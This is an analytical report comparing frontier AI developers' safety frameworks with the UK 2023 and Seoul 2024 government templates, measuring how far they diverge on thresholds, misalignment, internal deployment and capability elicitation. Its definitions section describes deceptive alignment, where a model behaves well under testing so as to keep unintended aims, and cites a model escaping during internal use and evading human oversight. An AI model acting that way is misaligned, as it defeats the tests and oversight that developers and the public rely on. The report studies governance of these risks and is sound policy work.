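# Divergence among frontier AI safety frameworks where government templates were silent

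## Safety frameworks, government templates and the idea of the test

A frontier AI safety framework is a published policy in which an AI developer explains how it will assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models. "Frontier" models are general-purpose systems that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced ones in existence. Companies define "severe" differently. When Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, wrote the first framework in 2023, it had in mind thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Twelve developers had published frameworks by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. They are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA.

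Governments have also set out what such policies should contain. The two early texts are a UK government paper of October 2023 and a set of commitments that companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The texts are fairly specific about matters such as risk thresholds and the conditions for stopping work. They contain little or nothing about models that pursue unintended aims, AI systems that do AI research, models used only inside the company, and how hard to push a model in testing. If these templates shaped what companies wrote, the companies' frameworks should be more alike on thresholds and stopping conditions than on the topics the templates neglected.

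### A threshold and its safeguards

Most frameworks center on a conditional rule: if a model is found to be able to do X, the developer will not proceed without safeguard Y. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, sets a "High" threshold for biology and chemistry at the point where a model could give meaningful help to a novice, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, in creating a known biological or chemical threat. This help is measured against what the novice could have done with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI undertakes not to deploy a model that crosses this threshold until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and to have appropriate security controls in place while development continues. A higher "Critical" threshold covers, among other things, a model that lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI requires safeguards during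 the development of such a model, whether or not it plans a release.

Under such a rule, someone has to judge what counts as "meaningful" help, and the rule only works if testing reveals what the model can do. The *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), a research synthesis published by the UK government, notes that developers still lack clear methods for defining acceptable risk and for linking a model's abilities to it.

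Companies also include provisions beyond the conditional rule. They promise to protect the model's weights, the numerical parameters that a thief could copy and run. They describe when they will test, who inside the company is responsible for compliance, and how they will revise the policy.

Two frameworks can differ on any of this in three ways. They can differ in presence, where one covers a matter the other omits. They can differ in content: OpenAI defines its biological threshold by what a novice could achieve, while xAI's criterion for deploying a model is that it answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted biology and chemistry questions on an internal benchmark. They can also differ in strength: Amazon writes that its developers "will apply" safeguards when a model crosses a threshold, whereas xAI describes thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize".

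### From the first policy to the Paris deadline

Anthropic (2023) put its Responsible Scaling Policy into effect on 19 September 2023. The company borrowed the structure from the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous organisms. Each "AI safety level" pairs a range of model abilities with the precautions Anthropic must take. The company promised to pause scaling or delay deployment if its ability to build models outran its precautions. It credited the idea to the researcher Paul Christiano and to ARC Evals, which later became METR. It also acknowledged "emerging government policy proposals" in the UK, the EU and the US, so officials and companies were already exchanging some ideas before any template existed.

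That same month the UK's Technology Secretary, Michelle Donelan, asked leading developers to publish their safety policies ahead of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. The government supplied nine headings. Anthropic had answered under them by 5 October, the date of the letter on which its *Our response to the UK Government's internal AI safety policy enquiries* is based. The companies' answers came out with the government's own paper on 27 October. The UK Government's press release, *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, listed six companies: Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta.

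The UK Government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) is the first of the two templates. One of its nine processes, "responsible capability scaling", amounts to an outline of a safety framework, with risk assessments, thresholds fixed in advance, specific precautions at each threshold and preparations to pause. Officials offered the paper as a "potential menu" and said it was not policy that anyone had to enact.

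The second template, the voluntary *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (UK Government, 2024), asked for more. The British and South Korean governments announced at the summit on 21 May 2024 that sixteen companies had agreed to it. Each company promised to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" by the next summit, which took place in Paris in February 2025. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) records that three of the sixteen, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, already had detailed policies. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute puts the eventual number of signatories at twenty.

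Bengio and colleagues report that, of the twelve or more developers with frameworks in November 2025, over half had announced theirs that year. This timing is consistent with a deadline having prompted companies to publish, but it is not evidence of what the frameworks contain, since a company can meet a deadline with a document of almost any content.

Two features of this chronology limit what a comparison can prove. Anthropic's policy came out more than five weeks before the UK paper, so its original wording cannot have followed that paper. The versions that METR compared in December 2025 are later ones, among them Anthropic's version 2.2 of May 2025, and their authors had both templates to hand. (Anthropic has since replaced that version: it rewrote the whole policy in February 2026.)

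The other limit is the lack of a control group. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories with no framework and two, IBM and Samsung, with documents of a different kind. Together with the twelve companies that have frameworks, they make twenty, which is the number of signatories. Every framework available for comparison therefore seems to come from a company that had signed up in Seoul, so nobody can compare these frameworks with ones written by developers that had not made the commitment.

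### Five terms

A model is *misaligned* when it pursues aims that its developer and users did not intend. Misalignment matters for severe risk because most safeguards against misuse, such as screening users or training the model to refuse dangerous requests, work by stopping people with bad intentions. These safeguards do not help when the harm starts with the model. Anthropic's 2023 policy acknowledged that autonomous systems might cause a catastrophe "even if no one deliberately intends to misuse them".

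In *deceptive alignment*, a misaligned model behaves well during training or testing to keep its aims. The conditional rule at the core of a framework depends on test results, so a model that behaves differently when observed than in use could pass every test and never trigger the safeguards.

*AI research automation* means AI systems doing the research and engineering that produce better AI systems. METR is concerned that abilities could grow or spread faster than anyone's capacity to oversee them. Automation also matters for the other thresholds, because a model that is harmless in itself might help build a dangerous one. Amazon gives this reason in its framework, warning that automated research could speed up the development of models with greater weapons and cyber risks.

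*Internal deployment* is the use of a model inside the developer's own organisation, often before release and sometimes without any release. Safeguards that begin at release give no protection while staff use the model before then. Theft is one danger during that period, and Anthropic's 2023 policy named another, a model that "autonomously escapes during internal use". AI research automation is also most likely to begin inside the developer's organisation.

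*Capability elicitation* is testers' use of prompting, tools or extra training to bring out the most a model can do. Poor elicitation makes a model look weaker than it is, so a developer may conclude that the model is below a threshold when a determined user could take it past one. In a review of its first year under its policy, Anthropic (2026) reported that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques such as best-of-N (sampling several answers and keeping the best) and chain-of-thought prompting (having the model reason in steps). The company judged the chance of a substantial underestimate to be low.

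Research automation and misalignment are linked topics. Under Anthropic's policy before February 2026, once a model crossed the first research-automation threshold, the company had to make a written case identifying the most pressing misalignment risks and explaining how it had dealt with them. A company that takes research automation seriously is thus likely to write about misalignment as well, so if frameworks diverge on both topics, the two divergences are not fully independent evidence.

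### The prediction

A policy team that had to publish a framework before the Paris summit would include thresholds, because the Seoul text contains a request for them and the governments that received the promise would notice if they were missing. The text contains no specific request about internal deployment, so how much the team wrote about it, if anything, would depend on the company's own researchers, lawyers and commercial plans. Those differ from firm to firm, so twelve companies' frameworks should be similar on thresholds but vary on internal deployment.

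The prediction under test is that frameworks will diverge more in silent areas, the matters a template omits or mentions without a specific request, than on the elements it prescribes. If divergence is about equal in both, something other than the templates is probably setting the level of agreement. If companies are more alike in the silent areas, the case for strong template influence is even weaker, because they would have agreed most where officials gave the least guidance. Neither result would rule out a weak influence. With only twelve documents, one or two companies changing their positions can shift the figures, and a small effect would be hard to detect.

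The prediction is strongest about whether frameworks include a prescribed element, rather than about its content. A government can ask for thresholds and get them from every company, even if those thresholds have little in common. The Seoul text leaves room for such differences, since companies may define their thresholds by model abilities, estimates of risk, existing safeguards or the setting of use. Wide differences in the content of a prescribed element would therefore not refute the idea that the template caused companies to include it.

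Similarity among frameworks in a silent area is evidence against strong template influence only if nearly every company covers a matter the templates don't mention. If nearly every company omits it, the tally is inconclusive, because companies that wrote only what officials asked for would also omit it. A bare tally would score twelve frameworks with the same omission as alike and wrongly count that against template influence.

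Researchers have compared company policies with the UK guidance before, for example in *Responsible Scaling*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). Such comparisons show how closely a company's policy follows official advice. The question here is whether companies' policies resemble each other more where official advice exists, and no published study appears to have tested this in full. The figures therefore have to come from inventories such as METR's and from new counts based on them.

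### Why silence is weak evidence

Governments did not choose at random which matters to prescribe, so any difference in how alike the frameworks are on prescribed and omitted matters may have causes other than the templates and chance. The UK Government gathered practices that some frontier companies already followed, along with ideas from academics and civil society groups. Many leading companies had committed to six of its nine processes in July 2023. Matters on which the industry already agreed were more likely to enter the template, and frameworks might be alike on those matters today even if the UK paper had never appeared.

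The opposite may hold for topics that officials left out. Some were probably missing because the science was young or because experts disagreed, and either would make company policies diverge even if the government's silence had no effect.

Both of these biases favour the predicted pattern. Finding more divergence in the silent areas would therefore only modestly support template influence, since the way officials chose their topics could have produced the same result. A failed prediction would be stronger evidence against template influence, unless it resulted from uniform omission. Even then, the evidence would concern two voluntary texts, one of them a self-described menu, and would reveal little about what binding rules can do.

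Companies could also end up with similar policies, with or without a template, because they copied one another or took advice from the same outside experts. Following a single topic over time would partly address these problems. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and California's Senate Bill 53 have since covered some topics the early government texts left out, so researchers can compare company policies on those topics before and after officials wrote about them.

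## How to record what each template said and left out

To compare company policies before and after officials wrote about a topic, we need a record of what officials had written at the start. A yes or no for each topic is too crude. The UK paper uses the word "misalignment" once, in a list of faults that outsiders might report to a company. Its request to test models for the same problem is in another chapter, under the name "controllability". Someone who searched the paper only for "misalignment" would conclude that officials had barely addressed the problem.

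### A four-step scale

Four steps are enough to capture such differences:

- **0, not mentioned.** Neither the matter nor a synonym for it appears.
- **1, mentioned.** The matter appears as background, as an example or as something a developer might do, without a request for action.
- **2, recommended as a practice.** Officials ask developers to do something about the matter and leave the details to them.
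- **3, specified in content.** Officials also describe what the measure should contain, closely enough for a reader to check a company's policy against the description.

A matter that scores 0 or 1 is a silent area for that template, and one that scores 2 or 3 is a prescribed element. Coders should settle their list of synonyms before reading, then copy out the phrase each score is based on. If several passages cover the same matter, the highest score counts.

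Officials often mention a matter only as an example of something broader. If the instruction it illustrates calls for a concrete action, such as running a test, the example gets the same score as that instruction. If officials only ask companies to consider something, or write that companies might do it, the example scores 1.

Researchers have scored companies against the UK paper in a similar way. In a study by the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge, 15 researchers gave each company 2 points for every practice in the paper that its policy met, 1 for a "maybe" and 0 for a failure. The centre put its spreadsheet online so that readers could change the scores and see the new totals. Scoring the templates takes far fewer judgements, but recording the deciding phrases lets readers dispute those too.

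The scale measures how much detail officials gave, not how firmly they asked. The UK Government offered the practices in its paper only as options and left companies to judge which ones applied to them, although most are worded as instructions ("Evaluate models", "Give external evaluators sufficient time"). In the Seoul text, the companies promise that they "will" do what the numbered paragraphs describe. A score of 2 therefore means advice in the UK paper and a voluntary promise in the Seoul text.

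### The UK paper of October 2023

The paper divides its nine processes into 42 practices, ranging from watermarking AI-generated images to vetting staff. Only one of the 42 headings mentions any of the four neglected areas. Under that heading, officials asked companies to evaluate models for "lack of controllability", which a footnote equates with "alignment". They defined lack of controllability as a model's tendency to use its capabilities in ways that neither users nor developers want, which is close to the usual meaning of misalignment. Misalignment scores 2 because testing is a concrete action.

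Companies could satisfy this request easily. Officials gave the example of autonomous replication and adaptation, meaning capabilities that could let a model copy itself and run on other computers. A company can test for that ability without learning anything about what the model is inclined to do. The paper's list of research topics also includes preventing offensive or biased responses under alignment, so a company could claim progress on alignment just by making its chatbot more polite.

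The paper also lists "deception and manipulation" among the dangerous capabilities that companies should test for, with lying effectively and persuading people to take costly actions as examples. A model might use these skills on anyone, including at a user's request. Officials did not mention that a model might behave well because it is being tested, so deceptive alignment, scored separately, gets a 0.

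Internal deployment is the hardest of the four areas to score. Officials warned that a high-risk system might cause harm "during internal deployment". They asked companies to consider safeguards for every stage, and listed internal use as an example of small-scale deployment. They also said a company might need security controls before its own staff use a model. The wording is tentative ("consider", "may include", "might"), so the score is 1, although a coder who gave more weight to the heading, "Adapt mitigations to the relevant stages", could defend a 2.

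In one firmer instruction, officials advised companies to deploy models in small-scale or reversible ways before large-scale or irreversible ones. A company could follow this advice by giving a new model to its own staff first. This precaution protects the public from a faulty release but does not address harm that begins inside the company.

On capability elicitation, officials wrote far more about outside testers than about the developer's own. They asked companies to let external evaluators fine-tune models, and to give them enough time and versions without safety mitigations, because users may get round safeguards and anyone who obtains a model's weights may be able to remove the safeguards. They also said evaluators should be able to study related models of different sizes and, where possible, all the components of a deployed system. This guidance scores a 2 on elicitation because officials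 set no standard for how hard testers should try or how skilled an attacker they should imitate, though it would be detailed enough for a 3 on outside access.

The score for the developer's own tests is only 1. Officials mentioned techniques for eliciting dangerous capabilities mainly to warn companies against publishing them. They did advise companies to set conservative thresholds, with lower "buffer" levels that trigger action early. A buffer gives some protection against weak elicitation, because a model whose capabilities testers have underestimated may still cross the lower threshold. Officials also acknowledged that many properties of models had no accepted evaluation method yet, which may explain why they set no standard. The 1 is the more relevant score for comparing frameworks, because a safety framework mainly governs a company's own testing.

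AI research automation scores 0 because the paper contains nothing, even in its footnotes, about AI systems doing the research that produces better AI systems. The closest passage is about training a model on AI-generated feedback, which officials suggested as a way to reduce harmful outputs.

Readers of the same paper can disagree about what is missing from it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, published *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023) four days after the UK paper appeared. MIRI's piece considered most of the government's requests fine but called independent risk assessments "glaringly missing". Yet officials had asked companies to let independent evaluators test their models, and had mentioned independent audits. Whether risk assessments were missing depends on whether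 testing a model counts as assessing its risks, so coders have to define each matter before they score it.

### The Seoul commitments of May 2024

The Seoul text has eight paragraphs. Companies promise to assess the risks of their models (I) and to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable (II). Paragraph III covers the safeguards that will keep risks within those thresholds. Companies also promise to set out what they will do if a model reaches a threshold, and not to develop or deploy it if no safeguard can bring the risk down (IV). They agree to keep improving their methods (V) and to assign responsibilities and resources inside the company (VI). They also agree to be open with the public about how they carry out the commitments (VII) and to explain what part outsiders play in assessing risks and checking compliance (VIII).

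Thresholds score 3. In its text, the UK Government asks each company to explain how it decided on its thresholds and to give specific examples of situations in which a model would pose intolerable risk, and a reader can check a framework for both. The publication page lists one later change, the addition of signatories on 7 February 2025, so companies that joined late appear to have signed the same wording as the original sixteen.

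All four neglected areas score 0, though some phrases come near them. Paragraph III gives "modifying system behaviours" as an example of a safeguard, which could include training a model to follow its developer's intentions. But the paragraph doesn't mention models with aims of their own, and a company could modify behaviour purely to stop users from obtaining weapons advice. Paragraph I mentions internal and external evaluations but not how thorough they should be.

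The promise to protect "unreleased model weights", also in paragraph III, comes closest to covering internal deployment. A model that only staff can use is unreleased, so companies promised to guard such models against theft. They promised nothing specific about how staff may use these models or what the models might do while working for them.

An early reader of the commitments noticed most of these gaps. In a post on an online forum, the commentator welcomed the promise to publish frameworks, considering it close to the best available, but regretted that the text did not mention scheming (a model covertly pursuing its own aims), alignment, control (safeguards designed to hold even if a model is misaligned) or internal deployment. The commentator suggested that much of the risk might come from companies using AI internally to develop more AI. The post is a useful check on the coding because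 its author was reacting to the text and had no theory about template influence to defend.

The table lists the scores and the phrases they are based on. It includes risk thresholds and biological weapons for comparison. Where a text scores 0, the cell gives the nearest phrase, if there is one.

| Matter | UK paper, October 2023 | Seoul paragraphs I to VIII, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AI research automation | **0**: no relevant phrase | **0**: no relevant phrase |
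| Misalignment | **2**: "Evaluate models for controllability issues" (deceptive alignment alone: **0**) | **0**: nearest is "modifying system behaviours" |
| Internal deployment | **1**: controls "might be put in place before even internal use" | **0**: nearest are "across the AI lifecycle" and "unreleased model weights" |
| Capability elicitation | **2** for outside testers: give them "the ability to securely 'fine-tune'"; **1** for the developer's own tests | **0**: nearest is "internal and external evaluations" |
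| *Risk thresholds* | **3**: "specific, testable observations" | **3**: "an explanation of how thresholds were decided upon" |
| *Biological and chemical weapons* | **2**: listed among capabilities to evaluate | **0**: nearest is "severe risks" |

In paragraph V of the Seoul text, companies promise to "take into account emerging best practice", but the paragraph does not identify any document and lets companies choose what counts as best practice. A generous reading could still fill some of the zeros with the UK paper's scores, because that paper was a collection of emerging practices. *Emerging Practices in Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Buhl, Bucknall and Masterson, 2025), which the UK's AI Security Institute features on its website, was a later attempt to gather such practice. It was submitted on 5 February 2025, too late to have guided most of the frameworks that companies were writing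 for the Paris summit that month.

### What ministers named a day later

The zero for misalignment was not due to a lack of vocabulary. On 22 May 2024, the day after the companies' commitments, ministers from 27 countries and an EU representative agreed their own statement, reproduced in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). They recognised that severe risks could come from a model's "capability or propensity to evade human oversight", for instance by deceiving people or replicating without permission. They also acknowledged the need to prevent the "misuse or misalignment" of highly autonomous systems.

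The ministers' statement is not a template, because it doesn't set out what a company's framework should include. It does show that governments at the same summit were willing to name misalignment in their own statement, while the companies' text omitted it. The drafters of the companies' text may have wanted wording that sixteen very different companies could accept, or preferred to let each company list its own risks.

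There is some evidence that the list of severe risks was left to companies. The Seoul text contains a procedure for handling severe risks but doesn't list them. Paragraphs I to VIII also omit chemical and biological weapons, which the ministers named as a source of severe risk.

This complicates the test, because misalignment and AI research automation are kinds of danger, while a threshold is part of the procedure for dealing with danger. If frameworks agree on having thresholds but disagree about misalignment, that could be because companies find it easier to agree on procedure than on which dangers matter. Biological weapons are a better comparison, because they are also a kind of danger and also score 0 in the Seoul text. If nearly every framework covers them, the Seoul wording cannot be the reason. The reason might be the UK paper, where officials did list them, or a view that the industry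 already shared.

### Whether "across the AI lifecycle" covers internal use

In paragraph I, companies promise to assess risks "across the AI lifecycle", including before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. The wording about training left much open, and Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, addressed one of the resulting questions. Another is whether the paragraph covers models used only internally. If "deploying" a model means releasing it, a model that only staff can use after training has not been deployed, and only the general phrase "across the AI lifecycle" could cover it.

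A company could fairly take "before deploying" to mean before anyone uses the model, including its own staff, because UK officials had written of "internal deployment" about seven months earlier. The promise to halt in paragraph IV also covers development as well as deployment. When the commitments came out, South Korea's science minister, Lee Jong-Ho, said in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) that he expected safety measures throughout "design, development, deployment and use". The ministers' statement the next day lists the same four stages, and neither list limits "use" to customers.

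Other official remarks suggest a focus on release. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul Summit* (2024) quotes Donelan, the UK's Technology Secretary, describing the companies' task as setting thresholds of risk "beyond which they won't release their models". When the UK government announced the commitments, it used misuse by bad actors, who would normally be outside the company, as its example of a risk that frameworks would measure. The ministers also described their own role as managing risks from "commercially or publicly available" models.

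The narrower reading is better here because the test depends on how a company's policy team would have read the text. Neither Donelan nor the forum commentator, who was looking for internal deployment, seems to have found it there.

If a coder accepts the broader reading, internal deployment moves from 0 to 1 in the Seoul column, but it is still a silent area because companies received no request specific to it. A more generous coder could score it 2, arguing that assessing risk is a concrete action and that companies promised it for every stage, including internal use. That would reduce the silent areas in the Seoul text from four to three. Wide differences among frameworks on internal use would then count against template influence rather than for it, since companies would have diverged on something officials had asked them to cover.

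If a general phrase could score a 2, misalignment and AI research automation would score 2 as well, because companies promised to assess the risks of their models without limiting the kind of risk. No danger could then count as a silent area. A general phrase should score 1 at most, and only if officials have elsewhere listed the matter as something the phrase covers. The lifecycle phrase narrowly qualifies for a 1, because UK officials had listed internal use as a stage of deployment.

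### A finer prediction from the scores

The scores rank the four areas by how clearly the templates left them out. AI research automation is the clearest omission, with a 0 in both texts. Misalignment is the least clear, because UK officials asked companies to test for it. If both templates shaped company policies, frameworks should differ most on research automation and least on misalignment, with internal deployment and elicitation in between. A random ordering of the four areas would fit this pattern one time in twelve, so even a perfect match would add only a little support for the templates' influence.

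The ranking also assumes that the UK paper reached the companies concerned, but some were more likely to have seen it than others. Six of the twelve developers with frameworks had answered the UK Government's request for policies in 2023, and officials shared the paper with participating companies before publishing it. The other six, Magic, Naver, G42, Cohere, xAI and NVIDIA, could have read it later, but their main guide was more likely the Seoul text. If the UK advice made a difference, the first six should resemble one another more closely on tests for misalignment than the other six do. Other factors, such as staffing, could also explain that difference, since Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta have far more people to write and run such tests than Magic or Cohere.

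## How to measure divergence, and the result for elements governments prescribed

The test requires scoring the templates and measuring how much the companies' frameworks differ. Differences in presence, content and strength each need a separate measure.

A reader can measure presence just by counting the frameworks that cover a matter. Comparing content requires asking the same questions of every framework. For a biological threshold, a reader would ask whom the model has to help, what that person could then do, and what they could have done without it. The strength of a commitment often depends on words such as "will" and "may", on exceptions, and on who in the company makes the final decision.

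### The disagreement share

The prediction is about how alike the frameworks are, but a count such as "9 of 12" shows how common a provision is. The disagreement share uses that count to measure how alike the frameworks are. It is the proportion of all possible pairs of frameworks in which one covers the matter and the other does not.

With n frameworks there are n(n−1)/2 pairs. If k of them cover the matter, each of those k forms a mismatched pair with each of the n−k that do not, which makes k(n−k) mismatched pairs. Dividing the second number by the first gives:

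disagreement share = 2k(n−k) / (n(n−1))

Twelve frameworks make 66 pairs. If nine have risk thresholds and three do not, 9 × 3 = 27 pairs are mismatched, and their share of all pairs is 27/66, or 0.41. This is the chance that, of two frameworks drawn at random, one has thresholds and the other does not.

For twelve frameworks, the share runs from 0, when all or none cover the element, to 0.55, when exactly half do. It changes quickly when the frameworks are nearly unanimous and slowly when they are almost evenly split. If one company departs from the other eleven, the share rises from 0 to 0.17, but a drop from seven companies covering the element to six raises it only from 0.53 to 0.55. A gap of 0.07 between two elements, such as 0.41 against 0.48, amounts to a single company and means very little.

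A low disagreement share cannot be interpreted without k, because the formula is symmetrical. A matter that one company in twelve covers gets the same 0.17 as a matter that eleven cover. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study from SaferAI, found that none of the twelve companies promised not to interfere with the findings of outside evaluators. The disagreement share for that promise is 0, as it would be if all twelve had made it.

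### Which frameworks to compare

A comparison can take in all twelve frameworks or only the three most detailed, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

The twelve are a mixed group. METR notes that Cohere and NVIDIA emphasise risks in particular domains and do not focus solely on catastrophes. Cohere's list includes malware, child sexual exploitation and discriminatory outputs. Magic promises a full system of tests for dangerous capabilities only once its models exceed 50% on a coding benchmark. If a document like Cohere's has no capability threshold, that may be because the company had a different idea of the document's purpose, regardless of the template.

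The three detailed frameworks have more similar purposes, but counting which elements each one contains does not distinguish them. All three contain every element in METR's inventory, including capability elicitation, on which government templates were silent, so the disagreement share is 0 for every element. With only three documents, the share for any element can only be 0 or 0.67.

The choice of these three is also open to some dispute, since Google DeepMind ranks fifth in Stelling and colleagues' scores, behind G42 and Meta. The better reason for choosing them is that they are leading developers whose policies researchers have compared line by line. But they already had detailed policies when the Seoul text appeared, so they probably took less from it than companies that had none. These three are more useful for comparing the content of policies, while all twelve are more useful for counting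 how many include a given element.

### METR's counts for the prescribed elements

METR's December 2025 inventory has nine elements. All but elicitation correspond at least roughly to something companies promised in Seoul. The table shows METR's counts and the shares calculated from them.

| Prescribed element | Frameworks with it | Disagreement share | Companies without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 of 12 | 0.41 | Naver, Cohere, NVIDIA |
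| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 of 12 | 0.41 | Magic, Cohere, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 of 12 | 0.48 | Naver, Cohere, Amazon, xAI |
| Accountability | 12 of 12 | 0 | none |
| Deployment safeguards | 12 of 12 | 0 | none |
| Security of model weights | 11 of 12 | 0.17 | Naver |
| Timing of evaluations | 9 of 12 | 0.41 | Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |
| Procedure for updating the policy | 12 of 12 | 0 | none |

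The eight shares average 0.23. The four elements at the top of the table, which are the closest to the core of the Seoul text, average 0.33. These averages are a better benchmark for the silent areas than the highest single share, 0.48 for halting development, because the maximum is 0.55 and a silent area could exceed 0.48 only slightly.

The inventory probably understates how much the frameworks differ. METR was looking for common elements, and it drew up its first list in 2024 from three policies. A provision found in only one company's policy was unlikely to make the list.

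Three of the twelve companies have no capability thresholds, although the Seoul text specifies explicit thresholds more closely than any other element. The passages METR quotes match its list of nine, but some entries are borderline. METR counts xAI, whose main biological criterion is how often a model answers restricted questions, which measures refusal as much as capability. If a strict coder removed xAI, the count would be 8 and the share 0.48.

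A generous coder could use a broader definition than METR's, because the Seoul text allows thresholds that companies define by estimates of risk. NVIDIA scores risks by likelihood, severity and observability, and Cohere rates the likelihood and severity of harms from low to very high. If those ratings counted as thresholds, the total would be 11 and the share only 0.17. The 0.41 figure is a reasonable middle value, but it depends on a definition that METR chose for other purposes.

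The counts for halting are even more sensitive. METR does not list Magic among the companies with conditions for halting deployment, but Magic writes that if its tests detect dangerous capabilities, safeguards "will be required in order to make our models available for wide use." Adding Magic would lower the share for halting deployment from 0.41 to 0.30.

The Seoul promise also covered both development and deployment, whereas METR counts them separately. Eleven companies have a condition for halting at least one of the two and only Cohere has none, so the share is 0.17. Only six have conditions for both: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. If both are required, the frameworks split evenly and the share is 0.55, the highest possible. The template can therefore appear to have succeeded or failed on this one sentence of the Seoul text, depending on whether a coder accepts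 a condition for only one of the two.

Accountability gets twelve out of twelve from METR, partly because the category is so broad. Any intention to set up internal or external oversight seems to count. Stelling and colleagues' separate scoring is consistent with this result, since no framework gets zero for governance overall.

Much of the disagreement comes from a few companies. The six frameworks with both halting conditions contain all nine of METR's elements, while Cohere, Naver and NVIDIA account for 13 of the 19 gaps in the whole inventory. Without those three, thresholds become unanimous, the share for halting deployment falls to 0.22 and the share for halting development falls to 0.39. A company that writes a thin framework tends to omit both prescribed and unprescribed matters. Comparisons with the areas where templates were silent should therefore use the same group of companies,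 or a change in the group could look like an effect of the template.

### Biological thresholds agree at the lower level

The Seoul text left companies to choose which dangers their thresholds cover and how high to set them. Their choices differ between biology and cyberattacks.

According to METR's list of the dangers each company covers, eleven of the twelve companies, all except Cohere, include biological or chemical weapons. The disagreement share is 0.17, well below the 0.41 for having capability thresholds at all. The Seoul paragraphs do not mention biological weapons, so this agreement must have come from the UK paper or from a view the industry already held.

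*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the wording used by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The table summarizes its findings for biology and cyberattacks. The companies name their levels differently, so the "lower" and "upper" levels are only roughly equivalent across companies.

| Level | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, lower | Significant help for people with basic technical backgrounds to make and use weapons with catastrophic potential | Help for actors with low to medium resources, leading to additional severe harm | Meaningful help for novices to create known threats |
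| Biology, upper | Significant help for actors such as expert-backed teams to cause damage far beyond COVID-19 | None | An expert creates a highly dangerous new threat, or the model completes the engineering work without human intervention |
| Cyber, lower | None | Help with high-impact attacks, leading to additional severe harm | Automated attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or automated discovery and exploitation of useful flaws |
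| Cyber, upper | None | None | Exploits for unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or new attack strategies carried out from start to finish |

At the lower biological level, the three companies describe much the same event, in which a person of modest skill or means gets significant help with a weapon. Anterola and colleagues consider this one of the more promising places for a common standard, but warn that the agreement is only in the text.

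Anthropic's own remarks show that a threshold's wording may do little to settle whether a model meets it. In the documentation for Claude Opus 4.7, in April 2026, the company wrote that it was hard to be confident whether a model passed even the lower threshold. It added that "many models already" met the upper threshold if the wording was taken at face value, because they gave significant help to the actors it described. Anthropic considered that reading too literal and said it would probably revise the wording. Its recent policy also no longer specifies in advance which test results would show that a model had crossed a threshold. Instead, the company has to argue convincingly that the model does not significantly raise the risk.

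The three companies have also reached different conclusions about their models. Anthropic provisionally treated Claude Opus 4 as having crossed its lower threshold in May 2025. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High later that year, while acknowledging that it had no definitive evidence. Google DeepMind concluded in November 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached its threshold. The models may have differed in ability, or the companies may have required different amounts of evidence before acting, and we can't tell which from the companies' similar wording.

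Other companies agree less closely on the lower level. Microsoft gives its "Critical" rating only to models that significantly lower the barriers for a low-skilled person to develop and deliver a known threat. OpenAI would rate similar help for a novice "High", and uses "Critical" for more advanced dangers. Magic describes a non-expert who can synthesise a viable pandemic agent, and Amazon describes a non-expert who can "reliably produce and deploy" a weapon.

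The baselines also differ, and this difference will matter more over time. OpenAI's baseline is fixed at the tools available in 2021. Amazon compares a model's help with that of publicly available research and existing tools, such as internet search, so its baseline can rise as public tools improve. If those tools include rival AI models, a new Amazon model could give a novice substantial help and still add little by Amazon's measure.

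### Cyber thresholds diverge much more

The companies agree more on mentioning cyberattacks than on setting a threshold for them. Eleven of the twelve, all but Naver, mention cyberattacks in some form. That count includes Cohere, which has a narrower concern with malware, and Anthropic, which listed cyber operations for further investigation in the version METR examined. Among the passages METR quotes, only seven companies define a capability level for cyberattacks: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, G42, Microsoft and Amazon. The share of company pairs that differ therefore rises from 0.17 for mentioning the danger to 0.53 for having a threshold. For biology it rises from 0.17 to 0.41, since nine companies define something that METR accepts as a biological threshold.

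Anthropic's lack of a threshold for cyber capabilities is the largest difference among the three leading developers. Version 2.2 of its policy described cyber capabilities that might need stronger safeguards but left the threshold for a later version. According to Anterola and colleagues, version 3.0 dropped the category without setting one. Anthropic still tests its models for these capabilities, but its policy does not require it to add safeguards, whatever the results.

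OpenAI's High level and Google DeepMind's single level are closer to each other. Anterola and colleagues judge that both describe roughly the same harm, large attacks on defended targets. But OpenAI's threshold is based on what a model can do, whereas Google DeepMind's is based on how much additional harm would follow. That harm also depends on who can use the model, how many people would attempt attacks and how well their targets defend themselves. A model could therefore reach OpenAI's High level before reaching Google DeepMind's threshold.

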